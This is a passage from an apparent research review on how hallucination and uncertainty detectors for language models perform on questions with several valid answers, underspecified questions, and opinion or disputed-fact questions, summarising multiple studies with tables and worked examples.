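Some questions have several correct answers. If 70 percent of patients with certain symptoms have one disease and 30 percent have another, a model that always names the more common one will be wrong about three patients in ten. A model's probabilities should match the true rates, so that a doctor knows to consider both diseases.

The fire triangle is different, because any of its three components fully answers a request for one. Take $p^*$ as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, and compare two models:

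| Model's answers | Chance of a wrong answer | Epistemic uncertainty | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "oxygen" | 0 | 2.18 | 0 |
| "Heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" at 0.2 each, "carbon" at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

The model that always outputs "oxygen" is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty is four times that of the model that outputs "carbon" 40 percent of the time. Semantic entropy correctly ranks the second model as more likely to mislead a user, but the concordance measure would count that ranking as a mistake.

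This matters most for the instruction-tuned models, which often repeat one answer. Tomov and colleagues found that these models had much higher average epistemic uncertainty than the base versions. Some of that increase may come from models that gave only one of the correct answers, which is enough for a user who wanted only one. The reversal at high aleatoric uncertainty may also weaken or vanish under a standard that accepts any valid answer, because a model with low entropy would no longer be marked down for repeating one of them.

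The impossibility result still holds under the changed standard. When a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, its chance of being wrong is zero if both are valid and one half if only one is. Because $p$ is the same in both cases, no function of $p$ can distinguish them.

Detectors' performance falls less in experiments that accept any valid answer. Yang and colleagues compared 1,288 single-answer questions from NQ-Open with the world-knowledge part of the original MAQA, which asks for complete lists. They judged each list by the share of its items that were right. The AUROC of token entropy, averaged over six open-weight models, fell from 0.749 to 0.682. The AUROC of consistency, which they measured by comparing five responses to each question, fell from 0.810 to 0.788 on average over five models. Individual models differed widely. The AUROC of consistency fell from 0.816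 to 0.621 for Qwen 1.5 7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B.

Asking for a complete list probably explains much of consistency's good result. A model that has learned all three parts of the fire triangle can list the same three every time, but if asked for only one, it may give a different part in each sample. When the full list is requested, the samples disagree mainly when the model is uncertain what belongs on it. Developers could reduce false alarms by requesting full lists for questions with a few right answers, but this would not help when there are too many to list, as with a request for a desert animal.

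Detectors can still struggle when a model is asked for a single answer and any valid answer counts as correct. Goloburda and colleagues found that every detector they tested did worse in this setting than on questions with only one correct answer, though all remained better than chance on average. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, scored each model answer by its closest match among the listed answers. Across six uncertainty scores, uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on those with several plausible answers. On their most ambiguous questions, the error rate was about the same whether semantic entropy was low or high.

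## Unclear questions, and how they compare with the other kinds

In the experiments so far, language models given an underspecified question have usually answered one reading of it instead of replying with a question about the missing detail.

### How models settle on a reading

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues studied this habit with number sequences in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023). The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if each number is four more than the last. It continues with 15 if the rule is to multiply the position by three and take the bitwise OR of the result and 3. A question that asks for the next number without giving the rule is therefore underspecified.

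The researchers gave such sequences to three OpenAI models. In separate prompts, they asked for the next number and for the rule behind the sequence, and took the most probable output each time. They counted the replies as consistent if the rule produced both the sequence and the number.

| Model | Consistent replies | Expected if the model chose at random among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
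| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The models therefore tended to use the same interpretation in both prompts, and the more capable models did so more often. Telling them to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference.

Bartsch and colleagues could see token probabilities only for text-davinci-003, but in most cases that model still gave the other correct numbers more probability than any incorrect one. They conclude that consistent output does not show that a model considers only one answer. If a model splits its probability 55 to 45 between two readings, always taking the most probable token never produces the second, but ten samples at a temperature of 1 would all agree only about once in 350 tries.

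Number sequences lack most of what makes real questions unclear, such as vague names and missing dates. These models are also now several generations old. Cole and colleagues studied real search queries in the same year.

### Repetition and likelihood in 2023

Cole and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Their prompts for ambiguous questions contained six worked examples. Three of these restated an ambiguous question clearly before answering it, so PaLM could write its own interpretation of a question before answering.

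They compared three measures of confidence. Likelihood is the probability of the model's output. Repetition is the share of ten samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, that exactly match the answer the model gives at temperature 0. Diversity, despite its name, is higher when the samples contain fewer different answers.

The clear questions were NQ-Open questions that AmbigQA's annotators had judged unambiguous. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on an unstated time or place. For AmbigQA and SituatedQA, an answer counted as correct if it fitted any of the listed readings. The table gives AUROC.

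| Questions | Likelihood | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Natural Questions | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| SituatedQA, time | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| SituatedQA, place | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

Likelihood and repetition were close on clear questions, but likelihood lost far more on AmbigQA. At 80 percent accuracy, PaLM could answer 26.2 percent of the AmbigQA questions when it used repetition to choose which ones to answer, and 17.4 percent when it used likelihood. For Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 52.9 and 27.3 percent. The order of the three AUROCs on AmbigQA stayed the same under a stricter rule that accepted an answer only if it fitted the reading closest to PaLM's own interpretation.

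The comparison does not isolate ambiguous questions, because captions elsewhere in the paper describe the AmbigQA set as a mix of clear and ambiguous ones. The interpretations also add text, and Cole and colleagues note in a footnote that this confounds likelihood. If the wording of PaLM's interpretation has a probability of 0.1 and the answer that follows has a probability of 0.8, together they have a probability of 0.08, which makes a fairly safe answer look unreliable. Repetition compares only the final answers, so the wording of the interpretation does not affect it.

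An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this effect can be large. The researchers had PaLM write both a long and a short answer to clear questions. When the long answer came first, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.656 and repetition had 0.848. When the short answer came first, likelihood scored 0.835. PaLM sometimes ran out of space before it reached the short answer, which may explain part of the drop. Ambiguity cannot explain it, because the questions were clear. Some of repetition's advantage on AmbigQA may therefore come from the format of the output.

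### Can a detector tell that a question is unclear?

Cole and colleagues also tried to predict which questions AmbigQA's annotators had labelled ambiguous. They used the disagreement among PaLM's answers, the number of different answers, whether PaLM wrote an interpretation, and PaLM's response when asked directly whether the question was ambiguous. The best method was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for calling every question ambiguous.

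Newer models have not made uncertainty scores much better at detecting ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six scores, including semantic entropy and CoCoA, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Each predicted AmbigQA's labels with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. One reason is that a model's answers also vary when it lacks a fact. They can also stay consistent when a question is unclear, if the model settles on one reading. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) likewise argues that answers can be a redundant or misleading sign of ambiguity.

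Part of the difficulty is deciding which questions to label as ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly every query is somewhat ambiguous once it is separated from the person who asked it. They give the example "Where is the world cup going to be?" Most people who ask this want the name of the host country, but a fan who lives there may want the cities.

Offering PaLM a way to decline did not help either. When two of the worked examples had the answer "Unknown", PaLM gave that answer to 27 percent of the clear questions but only 5 percent of the AmbigQA questions. Of the questions it did answer, it got 60 percent of the clear ones right and 46 percent of the AmbigQA ones.

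### One topic asked in three ways

Question sets differ in topic, difficulty and answer length as well as ambiguity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ambiguity by comparing them. Goloburda and colleagues reduced this problem by deriving single-answer, multi-answer and underspecified versions from the same MAQA question. For example, one original asks for the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and its multi-answer version asks for only one of them. To make single-answer versions, the researchers picked one valid answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question with a clue that fitted only that answer. GPT-5 then made the underspecified versions by removing a key detail from the single-answer questions, typically replacing a name with a vague phrase such as "that building".

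Human annotators checked every question. They had to edit 218 of the 592 underspecified versions, compared with 67 single-answer and 48 multi-answer ones, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little. The researchers kept a triplet only if all three versions passed, which left 539.

The first version of the study covered three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The revised version adds Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 and compares 16 uncertainty scores. None of the five is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its grades agreed with a human annotator's at least 98 percent of the time on each kind of question.

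| Model | Single-answer: correct | Multi-answer: correct | Underspecified: asked or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered all 539 underspecified questions without asking what the user meant. The prompt probably contributed to this, because its instructions to keep to one short sentence and "provide only the answer" discourage clarifying questions. Goloburda and colleagues say that a different prompt could make the models ask more often, and that they deliberately gave no instruction to ask for clarification. The results show that these models will guess when asked for a brief answer, but they are weak evidence of how often the models would ask in an ordinary conversation.

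### Scores on the three kinds

Two of the 16 scores need explaining. To get **stated confidence**, the researchers show the model the question and its own answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. **Semantic Density** measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the main answer:

$$SD = \frac{p_g + \sum_i p_i k_i}{p_g + \sum_i p_i}, \qquad k_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - c_i - \tfrac{1}{2} n_i\right)$$

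Here $p_g$ is the length-adjusted probability of the main answer, and $p_i$ is that of the $i$-th distinct sample. An NLI model estimates $c_i$, the probability that the sample contradicts the main answer, and $n_i$, the probability that it neither contradicts nor entails that answer. A low density marks an answer as suspect.

Suppose the main answer to the desert question is "camel", with a probability of 0.4, and the other answers are "scorpion" and "fennec fox", at 0.3 each. If the NLI model classifies these answers as compatible, the other two get half credit and the density is 0.7. If it classifies them as contradictory, the density is 0.4, the same as for a guess among three novelists.

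The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The last column pools the single-answer and underspecified questions.

| Model | Score | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 0.503 | 0.457 | 0.434 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| | Semantic Density | 0.741 | 0.528 | 0.660 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
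| Llama 3.3 70B | Perplexity | 0.680 | 0.213 | 0.483 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| | Semantic Density | 0.814 | 0.320 | 0.442 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | Perplexity | 0.510 | 0.209 | 0.409 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| | Semantic Density | 0.605 | 0.220 | 0.362 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

With the smaller models, the scores generally performed only somewhat worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. Four of the 16 scores did better on multi-answer questions with Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did better with Qwen. All 16 did worse with Gemma, where semantic entropy's performance fell from 0.605 to 0.484. With the two larger models, every score fell, most by more than half.

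Stated confidence varied most. GPT-4.1's ratings had the best single-answer score in the study, but their score fell to 0.295 on multi-answer questions. The single-answer score is based on only 28 wrong answers, so a few different ratings could change it noticeably.

The multi-answer column understates the difficulty of using one threshold for both kinds of question, because its PRR is calculated on multi-answer questions alone. Suppose correct multi-answer replies have uncertainty scores between 2 and 3 and wrong ones score 4, while correct single-answer replies score below 0.5 and wrong ones score 1.5. Each kind of question on its own would have a perfect PRR. But a threshold of 1, which catches the wrong single-answer replies, would also flag every correct multi-answer reply. Goloburda and colleagues found a shift of this sort in their plots for Gemma, where correct replies to multi-answer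 questions had higher uncertainty than correct replies to single-answer questions and overlapped more with wrong ones.

When the researchers pooled all three kinds of question, Monte Carlo sequence entropy had the best average over the five models, at 0.426. Semantic entropy averaged 0.425, so both methods scored only slightly higher than plain sequence probability, a simpler method that averaged 0.415. Semantic Density, the best method on single-answer questions, averaged 0.379.

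### What the underspecified column measures

The last column of the table cannot measure how well a detector finds wrong answers to unclear questions, because nearly every reply to them counts as wrong. A reply passes only if the model asks for clarification or declines to answer, and it fails if it asks "Which building?" but also offers a date.

GPT-4.1 gave 28 wrong answers to single-answer questions and 539 answers to underspecified ones. Answers to underspecified questions therefore make up 95 percent of its "errors" in this column, compared with 75 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. To score well, a detector mainly has to give higher uncertainty to underspecified questions than to single-answer questions that the model answered correctly.

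Two hypothetical detectors show how far this is from error detection. The first scores every wrong answer to a clear question above every correct one, but scores answers to unclear questions the same way as correct answers. On GPT-4.1's replies, its AUROC would be about 0.52. The second gives high scores to vague phrases such as "that building" and has no information about whether any answer is true. If such phrases appeared in every underspecified question and in no clear one, its AUROC would be about 0.98.

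All the PRRs in the column are well above zero, so uncertainty tends to be higher on unclear questions than on correctly answered clear ones. Goloburda and colleagues say that ambiguous input "deflates" uncertainty, but they are comparing it with wrong answers to clear questions. In their plots for Gemma, underspecified questions had lower scores than those wrong answers. The two findings are consistent if uncertainty on unclear questions usually falls between its levels for correct and wrong answers to clear ones. A threshold that lets correct answers through and catches most factual errors would then miss many unclear questions.

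How much uncertainty rises also depends on the model. Stated confidence was the best of all 16 scores in this column for Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.528 and 0.530. Both models apparently lowered their confidence ratings for answers to unclear questions, even though they almost never asked for clarification. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence reached only 0.305, although it had worked very well on clear questions.

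### Why the studies disagree about several right answers

In experiments on questions with several defensible answers, detector performance ranges from near failure to almost as good as on clear questions. The table gives the main results, with those for clear questions first. The measures differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable. The PRRs are averages over the models in each group.

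| Study | What the score has to predict | Score and measure | Clear, one answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | Distance from the true distribution | Semantic entropy, concordance | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Yang and colleagues | Share of listed items that are right | Consistency, AUROC | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Cole and colleagues | Whether the answer fits any reading | Repetition, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.82 |
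| Goloburda and colleagues, three smaller models | Whether the answer is valid | Semantic entropy, PRR | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Goloburda and colleagues, two larger models | Whether the answer is valid | Semantic entropy, PRR | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as a good answer. A model that always names oxygen as a component of the fire triangle does badly by the standard that Tomov and colleagues use, even though its answer is always correct. If any valid answer counts, low entropy is still useful evidence that an answer is correct, and the results for PaLM and the three smaller models reflect this.

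Scores for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 fell steeply even though any valid answer counted, so the target does not explain the drop. The cause may be the same as for the larger Gemma models that Tomov and colleagues tested. Those models' correct replies probably varied more because the models could produce more of the valid answers. If so, accepting any valid answer keeps detectors' scores from falling steeply only when the model can produce few of those answers.

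Mistakes in the answer lists could also cause the fall. If a list omits a valid answer, a reply that gives that answer is marked wrong, and every detector that rated the reply as reliable appears to have missed an error. GPT-5 marked 83 of Llama 3.3 70B's replies to multi-answer questions wrong, and 44 of GPT-4.1's. If half of the replies marked wrong were actually correct and had scores typical of correct answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.65.

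The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect this. Naming any member of a list should be easier than naming one particular member, and the three smaller models did better on multi-answer questions, but the two larger models did worse. Incomplete lists would explain the larger models' results. The clues that GPT-5 added to the single-answer questions might also explain them, because a more knowledgeable model could make better use of the clues. Someone would have to recheck the 127 replies by hand to find out.

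### Repetition or token probabilities?

Cole and colleagues recommended repetition for ambiguous questions, while some results from 2026 favour token probabilities. The fairest way to compare the studies is to use similar scores. Goloburda and colleagues tested one called consistency, which measures how much the given answer differs from the other samples. It is close to Cole's repetition, and sequence probability is close to Cole's likelihood. These are the average PRRs over all five models:

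| Questions | Sequence probability | Consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 0.580 | 0.511 | 0.069 |
| Multi-answer | 0.417 | 0.386 | 0.031 |
| Single-answer and underspecified | 0.438 | 0.358 | 0.080 |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, token probabilities worked slightly better than comparing samples on clear questions with one answer. When several answers were acceptable, the performance of comparing samples dropped less in both studies, although in the newer one this narrowed the gap without closing it.

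The results on underspecified questions conflict, and the grading rules probably explain much of the difference. Suppose a model interprets "that building" as the Chrysler Building and answers "1930" in all ten samples. Cole and colleagues would grade the answer as correct because it fits one reading, so the high repetition score would be justified. Goloburda and colleagues would grade it as wrong, so the same score would mean the detector had missed an error. The questions also differ, since a search query in AmbigQA usually looks complete and often has a most likely meaning, whereas "that building" has none without context.

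The output format in the 2023 study favoured repetition over likelihood, because PaLM's interpretations added text that could distort likelihood. In the newer study, the models gave short answers, and each model's answers were about equally long for all three kinds of question.

Instruction tuning alone does not explain the reversal, since repetition beat likelihood on AmbigQA by 0.794 to 0.698 with the tuned Flan-PaLM. But many newer models vary their answers so little that counting samples gives a coarse score. If one answer has a probability of 0.97 and another 0.90, ten samples will often all agree in both cases, while token probabilities still distinguish the two.

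Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that sequence probability often beat semantic entropy on ambiguous question sets, and they take this as a sign that grouping answers by meaning works less well when valid answers vary. Their figures for Qwen3 14B give this explanation little support. After a small trained network had turned each score into a prediction of error, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.483 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on TriviaQA, where most questions are clear, at 0.738 to 0.641. CoCoA, which combines both kinds of evidence, did best of the individual scores on AmbigQA at 0.538, as it had in the tests at BNY.

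## Opinion questions and disputed facts

A contested question, unlike an underspecified one, may already be clear, so adding detail does not remove the disagreement. Whether an answer counts as a hallucination then depends on why people disagree.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Some disagreements come from values or taste. "Should voting be compulsory?" has no reference answer, so neither yes nor no can be a hallucination. The factual claims supporting either answer can still be false. It would be an error to cite an invented opinion poll, or to claim that no democracy has ever tried compulsory voting, since Australia requires its citizens to vote. A score for the whole answer mixes the opinion with these claims. Checking one claim at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, could in principle separate them.

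In other cases, authorities disagree about a matter of fact or law, such as who owns an island or what caused a war. *Same question, different history* (2026) collects 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something, each with claimants from at least two nations. An answer is plainly false if it invents a claimant, attributes a position to someone who does not hold it, or denies that there is a dispute. An answer that states one side's claim as fact is harder to classify. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, allows for this by sorting statements into those the available evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. AUROC compares only two classes, so it cannot include the undetermined statements as a third.

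Finally, the public may disagree about a question that experts regard as settled, such as whether vaccination is necessary for public health. Public disagreement does not change the correct answer, so a wrong answer is an ordinary hallucination, and an answer that presents both sides as equally well supported is misleading.

Researchers have tested hallucination detectors on questions with settled answers. Ganesh and colleagues, for example, used TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. But no published study appears to have scored a detector directly on opinion questions or disputed facts. The conclusions below about how detectors would perform on those questions are therefore inferences, mostly from studies of how consistently models answer them.

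### Ten answers about a disputed island

China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim Loaita Cay, a small island in the South China Sea. The database Wikidata lists it under Vietnam, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it as a case where a reasonable model may differ from the answer key. If a user asks which country the island belongs to, a detector might sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Strict grouping puts two answers together only if each entails the other, while loose grouping requires entailment in only one direction.

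| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy, strict grouping | Semantic entropy, loose grouping |
|---|---|---|
| "Vietnam" (4), "China" (3), "the Philippines" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| "Vietnam" (10) | 0 | 0 |
| "China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim it" (10) | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence (4), the same sentence with "in the Spratly Islands" added (3), "China and Vietnam both claim it" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |

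The detector would probably flag the answers in the first row, although each repeats a claim that a government makes. The warning could still help, because each answer presents a disputed claim as fact. The answers in the second row all do the same, but the detector does not flag them. A user who saw only "Vietnam" and a low uncertainty score would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

All the answers in the last row report the dispute, but they differ in detail. The full list of claimants entails the shorter list but not the reverse, so strict grouping separates them. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) similarly objects that semantic entropy treats valid answers as evidence of uncertainty even when one merely refines another.

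Mixed answers are a problem under both rules. If five samples say "Vietnam" and five list all three claimants, the balanced and one-sided answers both score 0.69.

A detector that uses token probabilities can even rate a one-sided answer as less suspect than one that names all three claimants. The three names can appear in six orders. If a model always lists all three and each order is equally likely, any one version has a sequence-probability score of at least $\log 6$, or 1.79. A bare "Vietnam" with a probability of 0.4 scores only 0.92, and a higher score marks an answer as more suspect.

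### Moral and political questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) measured the entropy of models' choices between two actions in moral dilemmas. One action was clearly better in 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian or hit them. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, had no clearly better action.

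The researchers gave the scenarios to 28 models in six forms, using three prompt templates and both orders of the two actions. They drew five samples per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, all at a temperature of 1. They then grouped the replies by the action chosen and calculated the entropy, which they say corresponds to semantic entropy.

Most models usually chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and divided their choices in the ambiguous ones. A detector based on semantic entropy would therefore have tended to flag the ambiguous scenarios. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, divided their choices less evenly. Their entropy on the ambiguous scenarios averaged 0.7 bits (0.49 nats), which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree with one another. All four chose to refuse the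 mother's request at least 75 percent of the time.

Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced these firm choices. Size could also have contributed, because the seven models were among the largest in their families. One of them, Flan-T5 XL, had no preference training. The study may understate how often models would decline to choose, because the researchers instructed models that refused to answer not to refuse, and excluded invalid replies from the calculation.

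The wording of the question mattered too. If $p_z$ is a model's distribution over the two actions for question form $z$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $|Z|$ forms, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_z KL(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first term is the average uncertainty when the wording stays fixed, and the second is how much the choices change with the wording. A model that always picks the first action listed has zero entropy for any one form, but an entropy of 0.69 nats when both orders count equally. Three small OpenAI models appeared uncertain even in the clear scenarios, mainly because their choices changed with the template and the order of the actions. A detector that samples from one fixed prompt measures only the first term, so it would have rated these models as fairly certain.

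In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested consistency on more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, translations, and open-ended and multiple-choice versions. Their inconsistency score measures how far the answer distributions are from a central one. For questions with two options, the score ranges from zero to about 0.46, which represents a complete reversal.

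Models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 70B scored about 0.4 on related questions about euthanasia and close to zero on women's rights. Across controversial US topics, it averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. A person can have good reasons to answer related questions differently, such as believing that euthanasia is wrong but should be legal.

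Moore and colleagues found that base models were mostly more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. They measured whether the distribution of answers changed from one question to another, whereas a hallucination detector measures how spread out the answers to one question are. A model that splits its probability 50 to 50 between "yes" and "no" on every paraphrase is perfectly consistent by their measure, but its semantic entropy is 0.69 each time. A model that favours "yes" by 95 to 5 on one paraphrase and "no" by the same margin on another is highly inconsistent, yet its semantic entropy is only 0.20 on each. Base models could therefore be more consistent and still give more varied samples, which would fit the idea that post-training narrows opinions.

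Entropy can also distinguish between sets of opinions that have the same average. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents running on the same model discuss 12 statements and rate their agreement from −2 to 2. An average of zero can come from always choosing zero (an entropy of 0 nats), choosing −2 and 2 equally often (0.69 nats), or choosing all five values equally often (1.61 nats).

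When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had a neutral average, it mostly came from widely spread ratings, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast tended to choose the neutral rating itself. A detector would pass GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast more often, even though the average opinion is the same. On topics with a scientific consensus, the discussions pulled the models' ratings towards it. Low entropy is a better sign there that an answer is correct, unless the model has learned a misconception and repeats it consistently.

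### The same dispute in different languages

For *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built BorderLines, a set of multiple-choice questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Each question is written in English and in the claimants' languages, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

GPT-4 named the country that controls a disputed territory 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 percent of the time when asked in a rival claimant's language. For territories without a single controlling country, two answers in different languages agreed 65.6 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap between the controlling country's language and the rival's to 74.6 versus 67.7 percent, but lowered agreement on territories without a single controlling country to 56.3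 percent.

GPT-4 answered "Russia" when the researchers asked about Crimea in Russian, and "Ukraine" when they asked in Ukrainian. If ten samples within each language all agreed, a consistency-based detector would pass both answers. A detector that also translated the question would find the conflict. GPT-4 did add notes, mentioning in Russian that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. The researchers had instructed it to be brief and always pick one claimant, so the experiment does not show how often it would have described the dispute without those instructions.

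Models newer than GPT-4 also change their answers with the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English, and reports inconsistent stances in 15 of them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini earned full marks in both languages. Qwen3 Max scored zero in both, which looks just as consistent, yet the count of 15 seems to include it, and it is unclear why. If GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 Max also repeat their answers from sample to sample, a detector would pass both, even though they score at opposite extremes on the benchmark's key.

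*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) links such differences to national attitudes. When three models answered in a country's languages, their answers tended to follow public opinion of Russia in that country. The correlation stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 when the researchers left out each pair of statements in turn. The models therefore seem to reflect, at least partly, the views common among speakers of each language, so a user who asks in only one language would not see the views that appear in other languages.

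One proposed remedy is to retrieve documents and have the model weigh their opposing arguments. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports that this raised GPT-4o's agreement scores on BorderLines by 15 to 20 percent compared with ordinary retrieval. The scores count answers that name the country that controls a territory, so the method made GPT-4o give one side's answer more often. A consistency-based detector would therefore probably flag fewer of these answers, whether or not they mentioned the dispute.

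### How post-training narrows opinions

Post-training includes instruction tuning and often also training on people's preferences, which can turn a slight majority opinion into a near-certain answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the effect for two common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppose a share $p(y)$ of people prefer answer $y$ when they choose between two answers, and the starting model gives it probability $\pi_{ref}(y)$. The training objective is then at its best when

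$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer one answer and the starting model is evenly divided. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the preferences to the tenth power, and the trained model gives the majority answer 88 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it gives that answer almost every time. Semantic entropy falls from 0.69 nats before training to 0.36 with $\beta = 0.1$ and practically zero with $\beta = 0.01$, although people remain almost evenly divided.

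In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 separately towards each side of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the questions kept out of training, even when the model had originally leaned the other way.

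As training continued, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite point of view. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched that view, so asking such a model for the other side might not reveal the disagreement. Further training on identifying the matching answers restored much of the lost ability, and the models mostly kept their default opinions.

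The experiment does not show how certain the models became. Dierking and colleagues recorded only which answer was more probable, so a 51–49 preference counted the same as a 99–1 one. They also say their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the spread of answers at successive stages of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, at a temperature of 0.6. PRISM, one of their 15 tasks, covers topics on which people's values differ. On this task, the version trained to reason before answering had 78 percent less semantic diversity than the base model, measured as the average distance between the answers' vectors.

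However, an NLI model found more contradiction than entailment among the reasoning version's PRISM answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. A detector that groups answers by vector similarity might merge these answers, while one that checks entailment might keep them apart and flag a possible hallucination. In the Instruct version, which answers without reasoning first, entailment outweighed contradiction, so its positions, as well as its phrasing, had probably narrowed.

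Most of the lost diversity in these models disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent during DPO. The Instruct version lost 38 percent and then 23 percent. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances, and that preference training on widely used datasets changes them little. Preference training did shift the stances when the researchers built datasets with a wider gap between the preferred and rejected values. The strong majority effect in the formula can therefore occur, but it doesn't always.

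### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

Post-training can make a model's answers more or less like people's, depending on how much people agree. *SimBench* (2025) tests how closely models reproduce the distribution of human answers to a question. When people largely agreed, instruction tuning improved a model's score by up to 40 points. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of around 0.8, where 1 means an even split over all the options. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about three to one. On more divided questions, base models did better than tuned ones.

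The closest thing to a direct test of detectors on opinions is to compare their uncertainty scores with human disagreement. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) does this with 38 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, chosen because they have no correct answer. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several entropy measures rose and fell with human uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, even though the models and people rarely chose the same answer. High entropy on a survey question may therefore indicate that people disagree about it.

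A model can be overconfident and still rank questions correctly by how much people disagree. Suppose people split 90–10, 70–30 and 50–50 on three yes-or-no questions, while a model splits its answers 99–1, 95–5 and 85–15. The model's entropies are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.42 nats, which put the questions in the right order. But a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag none of them, not even the question on which people are evenly divided.

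## How grading against one reference answer distorts test results

Researchers usually grade the answers in a detector test by comparing each one with a single reference answer, or a short list, and labeling it a hallucination if it does not match closely enough. These labels are especially likely to be wrong when a question has several defensible answers, and wrong labels distort the detector's AUROC.

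### How an answer gets its label

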